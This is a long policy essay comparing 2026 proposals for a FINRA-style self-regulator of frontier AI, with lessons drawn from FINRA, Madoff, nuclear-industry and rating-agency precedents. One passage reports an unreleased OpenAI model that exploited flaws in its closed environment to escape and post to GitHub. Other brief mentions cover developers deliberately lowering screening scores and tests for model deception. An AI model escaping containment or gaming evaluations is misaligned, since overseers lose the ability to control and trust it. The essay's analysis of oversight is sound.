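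The SEC did worse on Madoff than FINRA, the private regulator, because it had far more information and never passed the accusations it received on to FINRA. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) concluded that proper follow-up of those complaints could have exposed the scheme at any time from June 1992. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the agency received six substantive complaints and conducted three examinations and two investigations. SEC staff accepted inconsistent answers from Madoff, and some junior staff on the case did not understand options trading. The inspector general found no improper influence.

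FINRA has no such excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, whose brokerage sold certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. Between 2003 and 2005, five sources warned FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, that the certificates might be fraudulent. One was the SEC's Fort Worth office, which sent a five-page letter explaining why the bank could not have earned the returns it was paying. The NASD's Dallas office cut its investigation short because staff doubted that an offshore certificate of deposit counted as a security. The brokerage paid a $10,000 fine over its advertising. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion in February 2009, when the SEC went to court after suspecting fraud for more than three years.

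Thomas thinks that a body with perhaps a dozen members would do better, because a fraudster like Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers. The record only partly supports this. Madoff deceived examiners from FINRA and the NASD, which had examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*.

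A small membership would still allow much deeper inspection. In 2008 FINRA had about 560 examiners for the roughly 4,800 firms under its main examination programme, or nearly nine firms for each examiner. An AI body with 100 testers and twelve members would have about eight testers for each developer, but the extra testers would help little if the developer chose what they saw. The Stanford case applies more directly, because a body set up to review models before release might also doubt its authority over models used only inside a company, and might drop the matter as FINRA's Dallas office did.

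### Brokers with misconduct records

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) is better evidence of how the system ordinarily works than two scandals are. It covers everyone registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people, using FINRA's public database of their jobs and disciplinary histories. The economists counted six of the database's 23 categories of entries as misconduct, including criminal convictions, penalties from regulators and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award. They left out complaints that were pending, withdrawn or denied.

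By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record, and about 0.6% had a new entry added in any one year. A settlement does not prove guilt, since a firm may pay just to end a complaint, but the median payment was $40,000, which is a lot for a nuisance claim. The patterns were similar when the economists counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorized trading.

Employers took misconduct seriously. About half of the advisers concerned left their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year, usually for a firm that paid less and already employed more people with records. Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27% had two or more entries. (The paper's abstract puts the share of repeat offenders nearer a third.)

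The economists calculated how many repeat offenders chance alone would produce. Advisers stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after their first offence. If every adviser had the same 0.6% risk of an offence each year, the share with a second offence would be 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6, or about 2%. The actual share is more than ten times as high.

FINRA seldom bars advisers with a record of misconduct. About 50,000 of the 644,277 advisers registered in 2015, or nearly 8%, had such a record. FINRA and its predecessors barred an average of 433 people a year between 2004 and 2008, and FINRA barred fewer than half as many in 2025. Many of the 50,000 had done nothing that would justify a lifetime ban. Still, FINRA leaves most of the punishment to employers and relies on customers to look up an adviser's history, though many do not know they can.

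We can't conclude from this that a government agency would have done better, because Egan and colleagues had no comparable group of brokers under direct government regulation. They found the same patterns among investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates directly, but about 84% of those advisers were also registered with FINRA, so we can learn little from the comparison.

Much of this would not apply to frontier AI. Firms that tolerate misconduct can survive in the brokerage business because there are thousands of firms and millions of customers who do not check. An AI body would have too few members for anyone to calculate a rate of misconduct, and its first serious failure might allow the harm it was created to prevent. The differences between large brokerage firms are more relevant. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, against one in 36 at USAA, although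 both firms had the same regulator. Advisers at firms whose executives had misconduct records were more than twice as likely to offend. If AI developers differ as much, a body that inspected all its members in the same way would inspect some of them too little.

### Expertise, speed and cost

Thomas writes that the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives several times, and has always concluded that its advantages in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in that conclusion, since without FINRA it would have to inspect every broker with its own staff. But it has also tried regulating some brokers directly. Joseph Hoefer, an executive at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, recalls in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that brokers did not generally have to join a self-regulator until 1983. Before then,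 the SEC itself regulated those that stayed outside the NASD. The SEC supported ending that programme because it duplicated the NASD's work and tied up staff.

Private regulation saves taxpayers money, but it may cost more in total. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told a House hearing in 2025 that his agency wanted an extra $100 million if it had to absorb the PCAOB, whose budget that year was about $400 million. The SEC either thought it could do the same work for a quarter of the money or planned to do much less of it. The PCAOB paid its staff better than the government would have, and an AI body would hope to hire people away from developers by also paying more than the government.

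The strongest evidence for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, although a federal agency regulated the plant and private insurers covered it. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States now belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other operators visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are not public, but the chief executives see one another's, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

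The political scientist Joseph Rees gave INPO much of the credit for the industry's recovery in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could close all of them, which gave every operator a reason to care about the worst performer. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after the accident, and from the 1990s competitive electricity markets gave many owners a strong reason to keep their reactors running.

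INPO began with a few dozen utilities, so in size it is a far better precedent for an AI body than FINRA. But most of its members were regional monopolies, so unlike AI developers, they could show their problems to visiting engineers from other utilities without losing customers. They also expected an accident at one company to hurt them all, whereas Anthropic's competitors kept selling while Fable 5 was off the market. An AI disaster that brought restrictions on the whole industry might lead developers to see their interests as shared, as the nuclear operators did, but ideally a testing body would be at work before that happened.

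INPO also doesn't show that an industry can do without the state. No agency supervises INPO itself, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down any INPO member's plants. An operator that ignored INPO's criticism would risk having an inspector with legal powers raise the same problem.

### The case for abolition

In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA and the other self-regulators that Congress has empowered, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". In Hoefer's summary, the complaint is that they are opaque, answer to nobody and exercise powers that belong to government. Critics can point to FINRA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act and to the price-collusion case of 1996. Thomas, who wants to copy the model, accepts that the people FINRA investigates lack protections they would have against the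 government, such as the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. He would write such protections into the law that created an AI body.

Defenders reply that direct regulators missed the same frauds, and the Madoff case supports them. Abolitionists can answer that splitting the work was part of the problem, because the SEC had the complaints, FINRA had the regular examinations, and a single agency would have had both. This is a fair point about information, but the SEC sent its own examiners to Madoff three times with the complaints already on file. They failed because they did not check his answers with anyone else, and making FINRA's examiners government employees would not have changed that.

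The objection about accountability is harder to answer, and it gets stronger as the membership shrinks. FINRA doesn't depend much on any single broker, but in a body with twelve members of equal size, each would supply about 8% of the fees, and most of the qualified staff would have worked for a member or hope to. Hoefer still supports a FINRA for AI, provided that the members have no say over which companies it covers and that a federal agency can rewrite its rules and review serious penalties before they take effect. Thomas would add independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers.

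Hoefer would also have any mandatory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. That would give abolitionists a regular chance to end it, which they have never had with FINRA. But with a dozen members, five years without a disaster could mean that the body had worked or had been lucky, so Congress would need to see what its testers had found and what the developers had changed as a result.

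## The proposals of 2026 compared

Four plans for a FINRA-style regulator of frontier AI appeared between April and July 2026. Thomas published the first in April, while he was still a law student, and revised it at the end of July. In June, Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) linked to his article and adopted the same basic structure. Hassabis published the plan that has drawn the most attention, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July.

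The administration has not published the fourth plan, which Bessent helped develop. The public knows of it through unnamed people who spoke to Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg, whose report also ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The table uses Thomas's revised version.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, under a new statute | Unclear: all frontier developers would be members, but Google has called the audits voluntary | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | Unclear |
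| Supervisor | A new agency built from CAISI, inside the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government; no agency named | SEC |
| Board | Independent majority; members elect the industry seats | Independent and industry directors, in no stated proportion | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source seats | Unclear |
| Funding | A levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
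| Risks tested | Catastrophic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, biological and other grave threats, deception, evasion of safeguards | Unclear, though cybersecurity was a motive |
| Models covered | Those trained with at least 10^26 calculations, including models for internal use | The same threshold at first, then a test of dangerous capabilities | Those above set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country | Unclear |
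| Power to block | Yes | None stated | Only once review is mandatory | Unclear |

### Thomas's statute

Thomas's plan depends most on Congress. His statute would create the supervisor, require every frontier developer to join the SRO, and exempt the members' cooperation on safety from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. He wants rules that apply before release because he thinks lawsuits come too late. A developer that had caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and since it knows this, the risk of being sued does little to restrain it.

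In Thomas's example of how the rules would work, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run a specified series of further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO does nothing, the supervisor can go to court itself.

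The April version left more power with the developers. Thomas wanted the government to recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates its members' work on risk, as the SRO. Every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. Each member would have had a board seat, and members' fees would have funded the SRO. Thomas dropped all of this in July. Independent governors would now outnumber industry governors by two or three, members would elect the industry governors jointly, and funding would come from a levy on computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold it. He also proposed building the supervising agency from CAISI, which already has some of the experts it would need, instead of creating an entirely new one.

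The July version is the only plan that clearly covers models a developer uses internally and never sells. Such models pose a real risk. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports on an unreleased model that OpenAI was running in a closed environment without access to the wider internet. Its instructions included posting a result on GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding flaws in the environment, then used them to get out and post the result. A review that starts 30 days before launch could easily come too late to prevent this.

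Thomas leaves it to the SRO to decide how dangerous a model must be to fail, because he doubts that Congress could write technical standards that would still work for the next generation of models. He thinks Congress could agree on the structure, since many in the industry want a federal law that overrides state AI rules, safety advocates want enforceable rules, and neither side can pass a law without the other.

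He also proposes a stopgap in case Congress does not act. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for organising industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The resulting body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could then refuse to buy from developers that did not follow them.

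### Google's audits

Google calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The white paper lists FINRA, NERC, state bar associations and the American Medical Association as precedents. The American Medical Association is an odd choice, since doctors don't have to join it and state medical boards license them.

Each developer would publish its own safety framework, which would define levels of risk and the safeguards for each, explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, and include a plan for serious incidents. An outside audit firm would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. The FARO would not test models at the start. Independent auditors would audit the models later, once the FARO had adopted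 standards for those audits.

Such an audit would catch a company that ignores its own policies, but not one whose policies are too weak. A developer that set its danger threshold too high could pass every audit and truthfully attest to its compliance before releasing a dangerous model. Google also proposes to protect companies by limiting auditors to a predefined set of documents, letting a company respond to findings before the report becomes final, and sending the final report to the FARO in confidence. There are good reasons to keep security flaws secret, but limiting auditors to set documents would repeat the weakness that helped Madoff fool FINRA.

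It is unclear how binding Google's plan would be. Google writes that companies "would become FARO members if they have developed a frontier model", which sounds compulsory, and it wants the FARO to enforce scientific measures of safety. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced the plan as one for "independent, voluntary audits" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). The white paper gives the FARO no explicit power to stop a release. Google also says that any number of agencies could supervise the FARO, and does not say how many of its directors would be independent.

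Google leaves harms from ordinary AI products, such as chatbots that hurt children, to existing law and separate legislation. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google "is helping define what counts as an AI problem" by drawing this line. That is true, but Thomas, who has no stake in the matter, draws much the same line. A body that also had to regulate chatbots would need a different staff and far more members.

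### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis runs Google's main AI laboratory, but his plan goes well beyond Google's. The body he proposes would test models itself, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories, and passing its tests would eventually be compulsory. Unlike Google's FARO, it would look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check that a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read.

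Hassabis expects the body to replace outdated tests perhaps every quarter. It would write the first tests in consultation with the developers and later develop its own secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. This order makes sense for a body that starts without enough experts, but it means the developers would help set the tests on which the case for mandatory review depends. Hassabis wants review to become mandatory once the tests are "effective and robust", but does not say who would decide this.

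Hassabis wrote that developers would submit models "up to 30 days before release", which is a maximum. On that wording, a developer could submit a model three days before launch and still comply. Kahn, however, describes the plan as having developers submit models at least 30 days before release.

The essay says that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but it does not promise them a majority. Hassabis mentioned an independent majority in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), where he also mentioned Turing Award winners as board members and said that he wanted the body to be running "before year-end". Before publishing the essay, he had spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies.

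Of the plans compared, only the one in Hassabis's essay includes a body that could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis does not explain who would order the slowdown or how long it would last. An agreement among competitors to develop more slowly would also risk an antitrust case, and unlike Thomas, he does not ask for an exemption.

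He doesn't name a supervising agency, an appeals procedure or a penalty for companies that ignore the body's findings. Kahn points out that the mandatory stage, which would apply to models deployed in the US market, would miss a model that a foreign government built for its own military.

### The plan inside the administration

The Bessent plan became public on 17 July, three days after the essay, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. It is the only one of the four proposals that names the SEC as supervisor. Kahn explains the choice by saying, incorrectly, that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. The CFTC oversees the National Futures Association, and FERC oversees NERC, although the SEC has done this work the longest.

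The plan also differs from the others in having Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, set safety standards jointly with Silicon Valley. Banks are large customers of the AI companies and obvious targets for an attack, so they have a reason to want strict tests where a developer might prefer easy ones. Banks may care much less about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

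Eastland and Cook could not establish what the tests would measure, who would pay for them or what the SEC would do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange at the time. The two reporters call the proposed regulator an "agency", which leaves some doubt about whether it would be private. Trump had not yet looked at the plan.

### Supporters and opponents

Most of the public comment was about Hassabis's plan. Altman called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block endorsed it. None of these statements commits a company to handing over a model. Sacks, who generally opposes anything like licensing, said the idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

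Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, understood why Hassabis wanted to start with voluntary review. But he said there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Others rejected the plan. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap for an industry bent on racing to the AI horizon". Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that "self-regulation is not viable" because of conflicts of interest.

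Kahn also cites evidence about FINRA that supports the critics. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA did not use its power to label high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year, although at least 13 firms seemed to qualify. Kahn still concludes that a FINRA for AI may be the most anyone can get from this administration.

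Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects for the opposite reason. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Under that approach, no public or private body would govern them.

### The stalled order

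Opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seems to have stopped the government's plan. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account, relaying reporting by the American technology site The Information. The White House had considered a public-private AI regulator and drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

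The account is second-hand and its original sources are unnamed. The draft order it describes fits Bessent's plan, but the account does not identify it as his. If accurate, the account would explain why three companies that had asked for federal oversight in the summer were by autumn planning a body without it. Congress offered them little in the meantime, with midterm elections due in November.

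The companies initially favoured different approaches. In June, Amodei called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, while OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a federal framework that would build on CAISI. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Hassabis replied that "the direction is correct" and referred to his July proposal. Three days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described as a self-regulatory body modelled on the US regulator of brokers.

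### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The new body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies meant to create it "on their own, without government oversight" and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

SAFA, as reported, therefore lacks the supervisor that defines the FINRA model. No agency could approve or rewrite its rules, overturn its decisions or order a developer to join. It more closely resembles the securities dealers' trade association before 1938, which had standards but no power to enforce them, although *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA.

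According to 李, SAFA would have four tasks:

- support outside testing of models before their release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how the companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

SAFA's planners have not decided whether it should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some planners doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add further tests. The planners have not worked out how the two bodies would divide the testing.

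Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the planners expect Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round. Some in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who would have little say in its standards. Leaving Meta out would also leave the three founders with the problem a common rule was supposed to solve, since Meta could release its models without waiting.

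The candidates suggest that the founders want political cover from both parties. ETV Bharat reports that they have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, to be chief executive, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office, as another possible leader. 李 also lists Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, but adds that nobody had yet contacted some of the candidates and that some might no longer be under consideration. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

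A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set one up to answer public concern. The forum's history gives some reason for this doubt, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it with similar aims and three of the four now think they need something stronger.

SAFA could still do useful work, because developers can agree on how to report incidents without a law, and a common standard for auditors would help whoever regulates them later. NERC also began as a voluntary council, although its standards became mandatory only after a major blackout. Thomas's stopgap would have put a voluntary AI body in a stronger position, because CAISI would have approved its guidelines and the president's sponsorship would have protected its members from antitrust claims. Without that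 sponsorship, three of the largest competitors in the market would have to be careful about what they agreed to, especially if they tried to slow down together.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, but Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

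Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although their chief executives had opposed a new regulator. Signing was consistent with that opposition because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own safety, as Zuckerberg wanted. Like the first stage of Google's plan, the accord uses outside auditors and sets no tests that a model must pass, but it lacks the FARO that would eventually have set common standards.

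Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reportedly has 120 days, which would end about 1 February 2027.

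Clayton formerly chaired the SEC, the agency that supervises FINRA (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). Few officials would be better placed to revive Bessent's plan. But his reported task is narrower. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes it as developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", which could mean a permanent regulator or just better defences against hackers.

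The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. This is law enforcement and has little to do with testing a developer's next model. Engadget also reports that Democrats won majorities in the midterm elections. A statute like Thomas's would now need their votes as well as Trump's signature, and the new Congress will have sat for only about four weeks when Clayton's 120 days end.

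## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Anyone designing a testing body must first decide which developers it covers. Those developers pay to comply, and in most of the 2026 plans the industry also has seats on the board that approves the rules. If the threshold for coverage is too high, dangerous models reach the public untested, but setting it too low makes small companies pay to test models that pose little danger.

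The administration has so far not said which models are eligible for its voluntary review or how the review works, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. In August it announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). There are good reasons to classify a hacking benchmark, but a start-up without contacts in Washington can't tell whether the government expects to review its model.

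### Compute, company size and capability

Thomas would base coverage on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. For now, he would require any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) FLOPs to become a member. He says only a handful of models on the market exceed this.

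A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOPs for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 FLOPs, or just over 10^26. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOPs a second, training would take about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million.

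A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against cloud bills. As Thomas accepts, the measure's weakness is that it tracks the scale of training and not what the model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model next year with 5 × 10^25 operations and stay outside the rules. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which delays this problem but covers more companies.

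Anthropic's June paper instead bases coverage on the company, using what Thomas calls "compound financial triggers". California's 2025 frontier AI law combines the two approaches by reserving its strictest duties for developers that have passed 10^26 FLOPs and have annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors already check revenue and spending, and a company-based rule can cover every model a company builds, including those it never sells. But a financial threshold may cover a large company whose model is weak and miss a small company whose model is dangerous.

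Hassabis would use measured capability, the criterion closest to what people are worried about. But someone would have to test each model to find out whether the rules cover it. Developers could run a short screening test themselves, but the score depends on how hard they try. A developer that wanted to stay outside the rules could lower its model's score by allowing few attempts at each problem or withholding tools that customers would later connect to it.

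The table shows how the three tests apply to the same four models, with assumed thresholds of 10^26 FLOPs for compute and $500 million in annual revenue for company size.

| Model | Compute | Company size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading closed model from a large developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cheaper model from a small company that matches it a few months later | No, if training took less than 10^26 | No | Yes |
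| An open-weight model that a small firm has fine-tuned | Only if the original training counts | No | Yes, if somebody tests it and it scores high enough |
| A start-up's first large model | Yes, if training took at least 10^26 | No, unless spending also counts | Only if it scores high enough |

The most serious gap in a compute test is that it can miss capable models trained with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, a thirtieth of Thomas's threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading closed models of the time.

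Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, and it adds almost nothing to the model's total training compute. If the original training counts toward a developer's total, thousands of small firms that adapt a large open-weight model could be classed as frontier developers. Capability scores can also mislead, because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may barely change its scores even though it makes the model much more useful to a criminal.

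The plans differ on start-ups. TechCentral reports that Hassabis would exempt them, along with academic systems. Thomas wants the criteria to cover start-ups that develop new models, so that their interests are represented when the SRO writes its rules. Thomas is right that being a start-up should not exempt a company from review, since a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous when a new company develops it. Congress could waive the fees for start-ups and still require the tests.

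A workable rule would probably combine compute with capability. Developers above a fairly low compute threshold would have to report their models and run the screening test, and those whose models scored high enough would go through full review. Thomas also wants a power to designate, case by case, entrants that are plainly structured to evade the rules. This power could cover a developer that set up a subsidiary to train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOPs.

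### Who should move the line

Any compute threshold that Congress sets will soon be out of date, so someone must have the power to change it. Thomas would give that power to the supervisor, which would also decide when to replace the threshold with a capability test. The SRO could offer expert advice.

His reason is that the members could move the line to their own advantage. Suppose that six companies belong to the SRO and each trains its models with 10^27 FLOPs. They could vote to lower the line from 10^26 to 10^25 without raising their own costs, and every start-up training between those two figures would have to hire compliance staff. They could also raise the line to keep newcomers from voting. SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would have the same problem because it would set its own threshold.

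An administration in a dispute with one developer, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic, could have the supervisor designate that company and not its rivals. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons for the rules it writes and would let courts review them. Designations should have to meet the same conditions. The law could also require the supervisor to apply the same published criteria to every company.

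### Foreign developers

Google, Hassabis and Thomas all want the rules to cover foreign models. Hassabis does not explain how a US-based body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit anything, which TechCentral considers the clearest gap in his plan.

Thomas would regulate the American companies that supply foreign models to American customers, rather than try to make the foreign developers members of the SRO. A cloud host or reseller could offer a closed foreign model only if the SRO had certified that version. This would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals, since a determined person can get round almost any block. Thomas thinks that is acceptable because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

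Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote or a seat on the board. Thomas's reasons are that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or test Mythos's hacking abilities. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

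That argument is strong for Chinese companies and weaker for those from allied countries. A Canadian developer would have the same duties as its Californian competitors but no say in setting them. Countries that buy frontier AI without building it would have even less influence, and TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no say in which models reach their markets. Google's white paper proposes reciprocity in the long run, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting the others' approvals. Canada and Britain could plausibly join such an arrangement soon, but one with China would require each government to trust tests it could not watch.

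### Open-weight models

A foreign developer that releases its model weights for free has no American sales to lose, so Thomas would put the duties on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it cleared, so that deployers would not each have to repeat the tests. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a retest. A business could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous.

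Deployers might find that attestation hard to give honestly. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken a model's safeguards, so a hospital that had trained a model on its own records would need to test it again before signing. The registry would be useful for companies that want to obey the law, but it would do almost nothing to stop a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them on his own computers.

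Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. His argument has some merit in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws in their own systems. It is weaker for biological weapons, because publishing instructions for making one does not give everyone a vaccine against it.

Open-weight models also limit what blocking a closed model can achieve. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Suppose the testing body stops an American developer from releasing an unusually capable hacking model on 1 January. If the estimate holds, anyone could download a model with similar skills starting sometime between 1 May and 1 August. The block would then still reduce the developer's sales, but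 it would no longer keep those skills from attackers.

A delay of a few months can still matter, because software companies with early access to the blocked model can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. A 30-day review would take up only between a seventh and a quarter of that time. The delay might also last longer than estimated, because some developers train their models on the published answers of stronger ones, and they could not copy a model that never went on sale. But many organisations take more than seven months to install a security update, and no comparable patch exists for a biological weapon. A body that covered only American developers should therefore promise no more than a delay in the spread of a dangerous capability.

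### The charge that this is a cartel

The competition objection has three premises: the largest developers would write the rules, following them would cost a small company about as much as a large one, and that cost would keep new rivals out. If all three are true, a safety body would protect its founders from competition whether or not they intended it to.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large American developers' plans "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he published the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, and that he praised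 Trump's opposition to self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump welcomed "tremendous self-policing" by the companies that signed the White House Accord, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Gomez competes with the companies he is accusing, but his main precedent is real. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it recognised three rating agencies, but it published no criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid these agencies for their ratings, and the agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. This precedent is more relevant to accrediting AI auditors, one of SAFA's planned tasks, than to regulating developers. A government agency created the barrier to new rating agencies, so supervision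 alone would not have prevented it, though published criteria might have.

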